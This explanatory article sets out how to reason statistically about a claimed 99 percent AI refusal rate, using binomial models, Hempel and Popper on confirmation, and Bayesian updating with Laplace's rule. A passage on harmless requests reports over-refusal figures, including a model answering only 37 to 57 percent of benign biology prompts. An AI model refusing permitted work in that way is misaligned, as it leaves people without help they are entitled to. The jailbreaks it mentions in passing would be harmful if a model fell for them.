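# How many tests support a claimed AI refusal rate of 99 percent

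## What a claimed refusal rate says

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that an AI model declines to help with. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will try to answer almost anything, and some users ask for things that no developer wants to supply, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or working ransomware. Developers train their models to refuse such requests. To test whether the training worked, they send the model hundreds or thousands of harmful requests, count the refusals, and publish the percentage in a system card, a document that reports the model's test results at release. A typical result is that the model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests.

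Read narrowly, a claimed refusal rate of 99 percent describes only how many test requests the model refused. Most readers also take it to describe requests that nobody has sent yet. Inferring the rate for those requests from the test results is a statistical problem. Engineers faced it long before language models existed, when they had to estimate how often a safety shutdown in an industrial plant would fail.

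### Trials, failures and two different rates

A trial is one test, usually one harmful request and the model's response. The trial is a failure if the model helps with a request it should have refused. If a developer runs 1,000 trials and counts 8 failures, the observed failure rate is 0.8 percent and the observed refusal rate is 99.2 percent, which anyone with the transcripts can check.

The true failure rate, θ (theta), is the probability that the model fails on a request drawn at random from a stated population of requests. A transcript does not show this probability directly. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes the definition from traditional software reliability, where each possible request is weighted by how often it occurs and the failure rate is the total weight of the requests on which the system fails. A language model chooses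 its words partly at random, so the same request may fail on one run and pass on the next. Each request therefore contributes its probability of failure multiplied by its weight.

Suppose that 90 percent of the harmful requests in some population are blunt, and the model fails on 0.2 percent of those. The other 10 percent are framed as fiction, and the model fails on 8 percent of those. Its overall failure rate is then θ = 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.0098, just under 1 percent. If the requests were split evenly between blunt and fictional, the same model would have a θ of 4.1 percent.

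Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which presents a statistical model of AI testing built for NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the particular questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the broader set of similar questions. Margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy because the test questions are only a sample of that set. Even when one model clearly does better on the test, it may be unclear which is better across the broader set. Evaluators often print one percentage without saying which kind of accuracy they mean.

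### What a given failure rate predicts

If θ were known, the chance of any test result would follow from it. Three conditions have to hold: each trial is an independent draw from the same population, the system stays fixed throughout, and every response gets the right verdict. Each trial is then like a toss of the same weighted coin, and the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k failures in n trials:

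P(k failures) = C(n, k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The product of the last two factors is the probability of one particular sequence of k failures and n − k refusals. C(n, k) is the number of such sequences.

For a clean run, a series of trials with no failures, k is 0 and the formula reduces to (1 − θ)ⁿ. A model with a 1 percent failure rate has a clean run of 100 trials with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With a 3 percent failure rate, the probability is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

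| Failures in 100 trials | Probability if θ is 1 percent | Probability if θ is 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 23% |
| 3 | 6% | 23% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 35% |

A model that refuses 99 percent of the time will get a perfect score in more than a third of 100-prompt tests, and will score 98 percent or lower in about a quarter of them. A model that refuses 97 percent of the time will also get a perfect score in about one test in twenty.

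### Two senses of probability

The 37 percent in the table is a long-run frequency. If someone repeated the 100-trial test many times on a model with a 1 percent failure rate, about 37 in every 100 repetitions would have no failures. The failure rate is also a long-run frequency, since it describes how often the model fails.

In the sentence "there is a 90 percent probability that this model's failure rate is below 1 percent", probability means degree of belief. The failure rate θ is a single number for a fixed model and a fixed population and doesn't vary from day to day, so the 90 percent cannot be about frequency in the same way. It measures how strongly the evidence entitles someone to believe that θ is below 1 percent, and it changes as evidence comes in, even if the model stays the same.

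Safety engineers use both senses together. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road. Their example has three sensors that must each detect pedestrians. Over 1,000 representative encounters, one sensor misses nobody, another misses one pedestrian and the third misses two. Whether a sensor misses the next pedestrian is a matter of chance (aleatoric uncertainty), and collecting more data does not make a miss less likely. How often the sensor misses is a fixed quantity that the engineers do not know exactly (epistemic uncertainty), and more data helps them estimate it. They represent this uncertainty as a curve over the possible miss rates. For the sensor that missed nobody, the curve is highest at zero and falls quickly, but small miss rates above zero remain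 credible even after 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues add that the two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to separate, but that separating them perfectly matters little because the same probability calculus applies to both.

The binomial formula starts from a supposed failure rate and gives the chance of a test result. A reader of a system card has the test result and wants to know about the failure rate. The 37 percent in the table is the chance that a model with a 99 percent refusal rate gets a clean run of 100, not the chance that a model with a clean run of 100 has a 99 percent refusal rate. To work out the second chance, the reader would also need to say how likely each failure rate seemed before the test.

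### Exactly 99, about 99, at least 99

Read literally, "99 percent" means that θ is exactly 0.01. This reading is technically convenient because it gives every possible test result one definite probability, as in the middle column of the table. But it is very unlikely to be true of a real model, since even a refusal rate of 99.2 percent on harmful requests would make it false.

A looser reading is "about 99 percent, within a margin", for example a failure rate between 0.5 and 1.5 percent. Measurements usually take this form, and it suits someone comparing two models or following one model over time. It is odd as a safety promise, because a true refusal rate of 99.6 percent would make the claim false even though the model is safer than claimed.

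"At least 99 percent" means that θ is 0.01 or lower. This is usually the right reading for a safety claim, because people deciding whether to release a model or build a product on it worry that failures are more common than stated. Nobody is misled if failures turn out to be rarer. The claim is true for a refusal rate of 99.6 percent but not for 98.8 percent, which would still count as "about 99."

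Zhao gives an example of this kind of one-sided claim for a customer-support chatbot. An assessor accepts the service only if the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation is below an illustrative threshold of 2.5 percent. The 2.5 percent limits how often the chatbot fails, while the 95 percent describes the strength of the evidence for that limit. If a developer writes only "99 percent", readers have to guess whether it describes how often the model refuses or how strong the evidence is.

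The one-sided reading covers a range of failure rates, so it doesn't give a single probability for a test result. The chance of a clean run of 100 is between about 37 and 100 percent if θ is at most 0.01, and lower if θ is above 0.01. How strongly a clean run supports the claim therefore depends on which failure rates within each range were plausible before testing.

### What the claim has to name

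A claimed refusal rate of "at least 99 percent" is incomplete unless it specifies which requests were counted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534 percent of the model's outputs will not violate the company's harassment policy. This is not a refusal rate, because it covers outputs across traffic resembling ordinary use, most of which has nothing to do with harassment. If one request in a thousand sought harassing content and the model helped with half of those, 99.95 percent of all its outputs would still comply with the policy, but its refusal rate on requests for harassing content would be 50 percent. A test set can also produce a higher error rate than ordinary use would. For the main safety benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company picked conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error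 rates do not represent average traffic.

A refusal rate also depends on the mix of subjects tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an overall figure for single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), the model scored almost two points below its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. Most of that gap came from requests about illegal substances, so a test with fewer drug questions would have shown a smaller gap.

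A claimed refusal rate should also come with the unit being counted. For long conversations, Anthropic reports the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. In its simulated conversations for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports the share of individual messages that comply with policy. If a model had an independent 1 percent chance of failing at each turn, it would score 99 percent when counted by message but about 90 percent when counted by ten-turn conversation.

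A refusal rate also depends on the configuration tested. Anthropic ran the single-request evaluation on Fable 5.1 in two configurations with identical model weights. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt, the model gave a harmless response 94.67 percent of the time, or roughly one failure in 19 requests. On the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, it did so 99.53 percent of the time, or roughly one failure in 213 requests.

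A claim about a hosted model's refusal rate needs a date as well as a version number, because public products often have further layers around the model, and developers adjust these after release without changing the product's name. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three places a refusal can come from: a classifier that blocks the request before the model has finished answering, the model itself, or a filter that catches the finished output. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has been sending the same biology prompts to commercial models at intervals. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the refusal score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 46 to 74 percent between runs. The model had written the earlier refusals itself, but almost all the later ones were blocks by a classifier. The score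 of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5 to about 80 percent within roughly a month.

Finally, the word "refusal" is hard to apply because many requests are not clearly ones to answer or ones to decline. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and who may be planning a celebration or a bomb. OpenAI now trains its models to give as much help as is safe, and scores them on a "safe completion rate", the share of responses that do not violate its policies. Anthropic likewise counts a response as harmless whether the model declines or safely redirects the user. Both measures can therefore count a response as safe even if it contains no refusal. This fits the definition of failure used here, in which 1 − θ is the probability that the model does not give the harmful help, whether or not it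 refuses.

Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere:

- *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, counts a bare safety warning as a refusal. Any substantive harmful content, even partial, makes the response a failure.
- *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question-answering, counts a refusal only when the model explicitly declines and also gives no substantive information. A bare redirection would not qualify.
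- Some automated graders simply search for stock refusal phrases. On one collection of prompts, *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent where judges who assessed the whole response put it at 20.9, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

*SomaliBench Eval* also has a third label, "unclear", for empty or garbled responses, and how a developer counts these can decide whether a claim reaches 99 percent. If 1,000 trials yield 975 refusals, 10 cases of harmful help and 15 unclear responses, the refusal rate is 97.5 percent, or 99 percent if the unclear responses are counted as refusals.

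A complete claim might read: "This version of the model, as served on the company's website in November 2026, gives substantive harmful help at most 1 percent of the time when given single harmful requests in English from a described collection." This is specific enough for someone else to test.

### Harmless requests

Even a complete claim about a refusal rate leaves out how often the model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused every request would have a refusal rate of 100 percent but would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety ranking of models from many developers, therefore combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate at which a model answers harmless ones of the same type. Anthropic and OpenAI also test separately for over-refusal, the wrongful refusal of legitimate requests. In Anthropic's tests of Fable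 5.1, the claude.ai system prompt that sharply cut the failures also raised over-refusal, but only from zero to 0.34 percent.

The rate at which a model refuses hazardous prompts and the rate at which it answers harmless ones can change independently. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused close to 99 percent of hazardous biology prompts throughout October and early November 2026. On 29 October it answered 37.3 percent of the benign and near-boundary biology prompts in the same benchmark, and a week later it answered 56.7 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had reported in September that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". Anthropic's standard tests cover many subjects, while SecureBio's harmless prompts are deliberately close to dangerous biology, where the classifiers around the model are most likely to intervene.

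## Why no run of tests can prove or refute the claim

Even if a developer states exactly which model, requests and kind of failure a refusal rate covers, no number of trials can prove that the rate is 99 percent, and no number of failures can strictly refute it. A single failure does, however, disprove a claim that the model *always* refuses.

### Claims about every request

Carl Hempel's *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)* (1945) uses the law of gravitation to explain why no finite amount of evidence can verify a general law. The law covers infinitely many possible cases, and many of them lie in the future or in a past that nobody can now observe. The claim "The model refuses every harmful request" can't be verified either, because after 10,000 refusals the model may still help with the 10,001st request.

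The second half of the study, Hempel (1945), *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, gives exact definitions. A set of observations verifies a hypothesis if the hypothesis follows from them logically, and falsifies it if the two contradict each other. Whether any observations could do either depends only on the hypothesis's logical form. Hempel's own examples are about white swans, blue roses and solvents, but claims about a model sort in the same way if the supply of possible requests is unlimited:

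| Claim | Can a finite run verify it? | Can a finite run falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused prompt 17 when the developer ran it on Tuesday | Yes | Yes |
| Some prompt gets the model to give harmful help | Yes | No |
| The model refuses every harmful request | No | Yes |
| Every harmful request has some wording that gets the model to help | No | No |
| The model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests | No | No |

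People who search for jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's safety training, are trying to verify the claim in the second row. One success proves it, but a thousand failed attempts do not refute it. They could verify the claim in the fourth row only by finding a successful wording for each harmful request. Refuting it would require trying every possible wording of at least one request and finding that none works.

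One failure refutes "always refuses" only if the report of that failure is correct. Hempel saw good reasons to allow any observation report to be withdrawn later. Suppose a grader marks one response as instructions for making a nerve agent, and a chemist later points out that they are instructions for making soap. "Always refuses" may then still be true.

### Claims about a rate

The last row of the table is a statistical hypothesis. In *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, Hempel (1968) writes the simplest kind as p(G, F) = r, which means that an event of kind F has probability r of also being of kind G. For a refusal rate, F is a harmful request from the stated population, G is a refusal and r is 0.99. Hempel calls such statements the probabilistic counterparts of "All F are G". The claim that a model refuses every harmful request implies that it will refuse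 the next one, but a 99 percent refusal rate does not imply any particular result for the next request or the next thousand.

A statistical hypothesis describes a disposition rather than summarizing trials that somebody has already run. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), gives the example of a regular four-sided solid with faces marked I to IV. Saying that the solid has a one in four chance of landing on III means that it would land on III about a quarter of the time in a long series of tosses, and this makes sense even if nobody ever tosses it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap makes a similar point about dice. An experimenter tests a claim about the probability of an ace by counting aces in a long series of throws, but the observed frequency is not itself the probability. Similarly, if a developer withdrew a model after 300 conversations, it would still make sense to ask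 how often the model would have failed.

The hypothesis is about a disposition, so it is logically compatible with every finite run of tests. Suppose a model fails 9 times in 300 trials. If θ were exactly 1 percent, we would expect three failures, and the probability of nine or more would be about 0.4 percent. A company that tested 280 models, all with a true failure rate of 1 percent, should expect about one of them to fail nine or more times by chance. Even 300 failures in 300 trials would be possible, with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. A model that fails 99 percent of the time has the same probability of passing all 300 trials.

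Even if the claim means "at least 99 percent," no run of tests can refute it, because any failure rate above zero, up to 1 percent, could produce any result.

Some mathematicians have defined probability as the limit that the observed rate approaches as trials go on forever. Hempel points out that a statement about such a limit logically implies nothing about any finite set of trials, however large. A model could fail to refuse each of its first million requests and then fail on one in every hundred forever after, and its long-run refusal rate would still be 99 percent. For a similar reason, Hempel distinguishes "All F are G" from p(G, F) = 1, which states that an F is G with probability 1. A model that failed only once in an endless series of requests would have a long-run refusal rate of 100 percent, even though it did not always refuse.

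"Always refuses" is a claim about every request, whereas "refuses 99 percent" is a claim about a proportion. This difference does not depend on how strong the evidence is for either claim. All scientific claims rest on incomplete evidence, but Hempel argues in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) that treating them all as claims about probability for that reason confuses what a statement asserts with how well the evidence supports it.

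### Confirmation without proof

In 1945, Hempel set out to define confirmation, by which evidence can support a hypothesis without proving it. He proposed that observations directly confirm a hypothesis if it holds true among the objects they mention. If a developer sends 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, "the model refuses every harmful request" is true of those 300, so the run confirms it.

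This definition does not work for a rate. It requires restating the hypothesis as if the observed objects were the only ones in existence. For a failure rate of 1 percent and 300 trials, the obvious restatement is that exactly three trials were failures. But a model whose true failure rate is 1 percent fails exactly three times in only about 23 percent of such tests. The other 77 percent would count against a true hypothesis. With 250 trials, a failure rate of exactly 1 percent would require two and a half failures, so no result could confirm it.

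The definition also applies only to simple formal languages, built from names, observable properties and relations, and words such as "not", "and", "all" and "some". These languages have no term for probability. They have no identity sign either, so they cannot express that two trials are distinct, which is necessary for counting failures.

Hempel also required that consistent observations never confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other. Yet three failures in 300 trials fit failure rates of 0.9 percent and 1.1 percent almost equally well. Hempel discussed a similar difficulty, in which several curves pass through the same measurements. He kept the requirement but left open whether a looser definition might work.

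By 1962 he had turned to statistical hypotheses, and he noted that the available systems of inductive logic could not yet express them. He considered Carnap's system by far the most advanced, but even it covered statistical hypotheses only in unpublished work.

### Refutation by convention

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable. Statistical hypotheses were awkward for him because no finite result contradicts them, yet physics and genetics depend on them. In the 1930s he proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as though the hypothesis had ruled them out. Under such an agreement, nine failures in 300 trials could refute a failure rate of 1 percent, even though they would not logically contradict it. Statisticians often use a similar rule in significance tests, rejecting a hypothesis when a result at least as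 extreme as the observed one would have a probability below 5 or 1 percent if the hypothesis were true.

The trouble is that neither logic nor the data can determine how improbable is improbable enough. For 300 trials and a supposed failure rate of 1 percent, the number of failures needed depends on the cut-off:

| Results count as refuting if their probability is below | Failures needed to refute a 1 percent failure rate |
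|---|---|
| 5 percent | 7 |
| 1 percent | 9 |
| 0.1 percent | 11 |

Two developers with the same evidence, including a count of eight failures, could therefore disagree about whether they have refuted the claim without either making an arithmetic mistake. People can have good reasons to choose a strict or lenient cut-off, such as the harm a mistake would do, but those reasons are not evidence about the failure rate.

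Any exact sequence of results also becomes improbable if it is long enough. Suppose the model fails on trials 17, 120 and 288 and refuses on the other 297. At a failure rate of 1 percent, one would expect three failures in 300 trials, but the probability of failures on exactly those three trials is about one in 20 million. In a test of 1,000 trials, the most probable sequence is a refusal on every trial, and even that has a probability of only one in 23,000. If every very improbable result refuted the hypothesis, every long test would refute it, whatever the results.

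Popper proposed looking at the frequency of failures instead of their exact order, and requiring an effect that experimenters can reproduce. This helps, because at a failure rate of 1 percent, two successive tests of 300 trials would both produce nine or more failures only about once in 77,000 attempts. But somebody still has to decide which feature of the results matters, since an ordinary number of failures may still fall in a very unusual pattern.

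Hempel found a related ambiguity in a rule from the statistician Harald Cramér. Under this rule, an outcome is practically certain to occur in a single trial if its probability is very close to one, and practically certain not to occur if its probability is very close to zero. Hempel imagines 1,000 urns. In the first, 99 percent of the balls are white, and in the other 999 all the balls are black. Somebody picks an urn at random, happens to get the first one, and draws a ball. The ball is practically certain to be white if we describe the draw as one from the first urn, but practically certain not to be white if we describe it as one from an urn picked at random, because the probability of white is then only about 0.1 percent. Both descriptions are true. Hempel's remedy is to use all the relevant evidence, which here includes the fact that the first urn was picked.

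### Comparing rival failure rates

Bayesian statisticians avoid the cut-off by asking how probable the results are under each failure rate that might be true, rather than judging whether they are improbable under one rate.

At a failure rate of 1 percent, the probability of exactly nine failures in 300 trials is about 0.26 percent. At 3 percent, it is about 13 percent. The ratio between them, called the likelihood ratio, is:

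P(9 failures if θ = 0.03) / P(9 failures if θ = 0.01) = (0.03 / 0.01)⁹ × (0.97 / 0.99)²⁹¹ ≈ 52

The results are about 52 times more probable if the model fails 3 percent of the time than if it fails 1 percent of the time, so they favour the higher rate.

The low probability of any exact sequence is no longer a problem when two failure rates are compared. Any particular ordering of nine failures and 291 refusals has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ at a failure rate of 1 percent and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ at 3 percent. Both probabilities are tiny, but the second is 52 times the first. The number of possible orderings is the same at both rates, so it cancels out of the ratio.

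Nine failures in 300 tests would be far too few for a model that fails 10 percent of the time, and are about 1,100 times more probable if the failure rate is 1 percent. If those were the only two possible rates, the nine failures would be strong evidence for the 1 percent rate, even though they would count as refuting it under a 1 percent significance cut-off. How strongly a result counts against a hypothesis depends on whether another hypothesis explains it better.

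At any failure rate strictly between 0 and 100 percent, every possible test result has a nonzero probability, so the likelihood ratio between two such rates is never zero or infinite. If someone starts out thinking that both rates are possible, no finite run of tests can reduce the probability of either to zero. In the binomial model, a single correctly graded failure rules out a failure rate of exactly zero, but not a rate of one in a billion.

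### Two meanings of "confirm"

A developer might announce that its tests "confirm" a refusal rate of 99 percent. This could mean that the tests made the claim more probable than before, or that they made it highly probable. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, by the philosophers John Earman and Wesley Salmon, points out that Carl Hempel must have meant the first. Hempel holds that seeing one black raven confirms that all ravens are black, but one raven would surely not raise the probability of that hypothesis even to 50 percent.

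Evidence can raise a probability considerably without making it high. Suppose an assessor thinks that a model's failure rate is either 1 percent or 3 percent, and gives the lower rate a probability of 5 percent. A run of 100 trials without a failure is almost eight times more probable at the lower rate, so it raises the assessor's probability for that rate from 5 to about 29 percent. The run has confirmed the lower rate in the sense of making it more probable, but the assessor should still think that the model probably fails 3 percent of the time.

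The reverse can also happen. If the assessor had first given the lower rate a probability of 95 percent, and the model had failed the first trial, the probability would have dropped to about 86 percent. The failure is evidence against the lower rate, but that rate is still much more probable than the other.

Hempel (1981) argues in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction* that accepting a hypothesis outright once its probability passes some high threshold, such as 0.99, leads to the lottery paradox. Suppose a developer knows that a model failed on exactly one of 1,000 prompts but has lost the record of which one. For each prompt, the probability that the model refused it is 99.9 percent. Under the rule, the developer should accept that the model refused the first prompt, the second, and so on through all 1,000. But the developer also knows that it failed on one of them, so the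 rule leads to a contradiction.

### Why more trials do not bring certainty

The law of large numbers may seem to offer a way out. It states that, if the trials are independent and the failure rate stays fixed, the observed rate will probably be close to the true rate in a long run, and that this probability approaches 100 percent as the run gets longer. For a model with a true failure rate of 1 percent, the improvement is rapid:

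| Trials | Probability that the observed failure rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 percent |
|---|---|
| 300 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | About 99.9999% |

The probability that the observed rate is close to the true one approaches 100 percent as trials are added, but never reaches it after a finite number. Hempel writes that for any margin, some sample size makes it "practically certain" that the observed rate will fall within that margin of the true rate. This strongly supports the conclusion but does not make it follow logically. In rare tests the observed rate can be far from the true one, and the count of failures may not show it.

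Like the binomial formula, the table assumes a known failure rate, but a developer has to estimate that rate from test results. Running more trials also cannot show whether the law's conditions are met. For example, 10,000 near-copies of the same prompt are not 10,000 independent trials.

### When a developer can test everything

Tests can settle the claim, however, if it covers only a fixed list of prompts and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because a developer can then run the whole list. If the list has 1,000 prompts and the model fails on exactly 10, its refusal rate on that list is exactly 99 percent, and anyone who accepts the graders' verdicts has to accept the rate. An eleventh failure would prove the claim of "at least 99 percent" false. In Hempel's terms, the claim is a combination of 1,000 statements about particular prompts, and observation can settle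 each of them.

The condition that the model always gives the same answer is hard to meet. A developer can set the model to always pick the most probable next word, but small rounding differences between runs can still change an answer. If a prompt has a 2 percent chance of producing a failure, the model will pass a single run of that prompt 98 percent of the time. Running the whole list once therefore does not establish the failure rate even for the prompts on the list, and the developer must still estimate it from a sample of runs.

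The set of possible requests is finite because every model has a limit on how much text it can take in, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words. Most are gibberish, yet even the meaningful ones are far too many to test. A test of 1,000 prompts leaves out almost all the meaningful ones, including small rewordings of the prompts tested.

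## How each test changes belief about the failure rate

A developer who cannot test every request can still work out how far each result should shift belief about the failure rate. The tool for this is Bayes's theorem, which follows from the ordinary rules of probability. For a hypothesis h and a set of results s, it reads:

P(h | s) = P(h) × P(s | h) / P(s)

The upright bar means "given". P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes the results into account, and P(h | s) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(s | h) is the likelihood, the probability of those results if the hypothesis is true. P(s) is the average of the likelihoods over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Dividing by P(s) makes the posteriors add up to 1.

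In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of an 1814 work, Laplace (1902) describes how to reason from an event to its possible causes. The probability of each cause, given the event, is the cause's prior probability times the chance that it would produce the event, divided by the sum of these products for all possible causes. In a refusal test, the event is the record of refusals and failures, and the possible causes are the different failure rates the model might have.

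### Two rival failure rates

Suppose an assessor considers only two failure rates: 1 percent, which would make the claim "at least 99 percent" true, and 2 percent, which would make it false. When the assessor compares two hypotheses, P(s) cancels out and the theorem takes a simpler form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A refusal has a probability of 0.99 at the lower failure rate and 0.98 at the higher one, so each refusal multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by 0.99 / 0.98, or about 1.01. One refusal is very weak evidence, but 300 in a row multiply the odds by (0.99 / 0.98)³⁰⁰, or about 21. An assessor who started at even odds would then give the lower rate a probability of about 95 percent. An assessor who started at odds of ten to one against it would give it a probability of about 68 percent.

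A failure has a probability of 0.01 at the lower rate and 0.02 at the higher one, so each failure halves the odds in favor of the lower rate. If one of the 300 trials is a failure, the likelihood ratio drops from about 21 to about 10. It takes roughly 68 refusals to make up for a single failure, because a refusal is very likely under both rates and so changes the odds only slightly.

The factor of 21 applies only to those two rates. The same clean run is about 4.5 times more probable at a failure rate of 0.5 percent than at 1 percent, and about 15 times more probable at 0.1 percent. An assessor who wants to know whether θ is below 0.01 has to consider all the values θ could have.

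### Every possible failure rate

θ can be any number from 0 to 1. The assessor can't list a separate probability for each value, so they draw a curve over the whole range, called a probability density. The area under the curve between two values is the probability that θ lies between them. A flat curve, called the uniform prior, gives a 1 percent probability that θ is below 0.01 and a 50 percent probability that it is below one half.

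Statisticians often choose the curve from a family called the beta distributions, because these make the updating easy. The height of the curve Beta(a, b) at θ is proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

The positive numbers a and b set the shape of the Beta(a, b) distribution, and its average is a / (a + b). Its density at failure rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). In Beta(1, 1) both exponents are zero, so the curve is flat.

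If the model then fails k times in n trials, the likelihood is proportional to θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents:

θᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

The assessor updates the curve by adding the number of failures to a and the number of refusals to b, which gives Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

After n refusals in a row, the uniform prior on the failure rate θ becomes Beta(1, n + 1), and the probability that θ is below 0.01 is 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

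| Results so far | Curve | Probability that θ is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 1% |
| 10 refusals | Beta(1, 11) | 10% |
| 100 refusals | Beta(1, 101) | 64% |
| 298 refusals | Beta(1, 299) | 95% |
| 298 refusals, then a failure | Beta(2, 299) | 80% |

The failure on trial 299 also moves the curve's peak from zero to about 0.33 percent, and the curve's height at zero falls to nothing. The model would have to refuse another 173 requests in a row to bring the probability back to 95 percent.

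The assessor can update after every trial or once at the end and get the same result. After the first 100 refusals, the curve is Beta(1, 101). Using that as the prior for the next 198 refusals gives Beta(1, 299), the same curve as updating on all 298 at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) makes the general point that the posterior from one update can serve as the prior for the next.

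All these percentages depend on the uniform prior, which gives a 50 percent chance that the model fails more than half the time. That is a strange assumption about a model trained to refuse.

### Predicting the next trial

If the failure rate θ were known, the chance that the model refuses the next harmful request would be 1 − θ. Since θ is unknown, that chance is the average of 1 − θ over the posterior curve.

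Laplace illustrates this averaging with an urn that holds two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. This result is certain if both balls are white and has a probability of 1/4 if only one is. Laplace treats these two cases as equally likely beforehand, so their posterior probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. The probability that a third draw is white is then 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

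For a refusal test with a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and its average gives the chance that the next trial is a failure:

P(next trial is a failure) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a failure as if the assessor had seen one failure and one refusal before the test began. After 298 refusals and no failures, the chance of a failure on the next trial is 1 in 300. If that trial is a failure, the chance for the one after it nearly doubles, to 2 in 301.

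Engineers use the rule. In a BMW example, three sensors each had 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian and missed zero, one and two times. Werling and colleagues put their chances of a miss at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002.

Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He took recorded history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. He immediately added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that many critics ignored this remark and rejected the rule because the sunrise figure seemed absurd. The rule is meant for someone who knows nothing except the count. An assessor usually knows more about a language model, such as how often its predecessor failed, and should use that knowledge.

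### Predicting the next 300 trials

The chance that the next z trials are all refusals is the average of (1 − θ)ᶻ over the posterior curve. After n refusals and no failures, again from a uniform prior, it comes to:

P(next z trials are all refusals) = (n + 1) / (n + z + 1)

After 298 refusals in a row, the probability under Laplace's rule of succession that the next 300 tests all end in refusal is 299/599, just under one half. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives the general result that an unbroken run of N has a 50 percent chance of continuing for another N + 1 tests.

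The result is consistent with the 95 percent probability that θ is below 0.01, because a model can meet the 99 percent claim and still fail at least once in 300 requests. A model with a failure rate of 0.3 percent would do so in about 59 percent of such tests. A developer who has just finished a clean run of 298 should therefore not be surprised if a second run of similar length includes a failure, and should not promise a customer that the model will refuse all of the next 300 harmful requests.

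For someone who doesn't know the failure rate, each further refusal is evidence that the rate is low, so it raises the probability of the refusals after it. The chance that the next 300 trials all end in refusal is therefore higher than the 37 percent found by raising 299/300, the chance of a refusal on the next trial, to the power of 300. That calculation treats the failure rate as if it were known to be exactly 1 in 300.

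Mathematicians have long found these predictions too cautious for laws of nature. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the argument to Augustus De Morgan, who in 1847 considered 100 favourable cases with 1,000 still to examine. The rule of succession puts the odds at 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being favourable. De Morgan accepted the arithmetic but regarded such probabilities as minimums, which other knowledge could raise. Harold Jeffreys later objected that the rule did not describe his beliefs "or anybody else's".

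The trouble arises because a uniform prior gives zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so no number of refusals can raise the probability of "the model always refuses" above zero. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving the general law a prior probability of one half and spreading the other half evenly over the remaining rates. After 298 refusals, "always refuses" would then have a probability of 299/300, and the chance of another 300 refusals would be about 99.8 percent. This prior may suit a law of physics, but few assessors would start from even odds that a language model never fails.

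### Exchangeability

The calculations so far have treated the trials as independent draws with one fixed but unknown failure rate. Bruno de Finetti (1937) showed in *La prévision* that an assessor can reach the same calculations from a simpler judgement, called exchangeability.

An assessor judges a series of trials exchangeable if they think the order of the results doesn't affect the probability of the series. If three exchangeable trials include one failure, it is equally likely to come first, second or third. With a uniform prior, each of these three sequences has a probability of 1/12.

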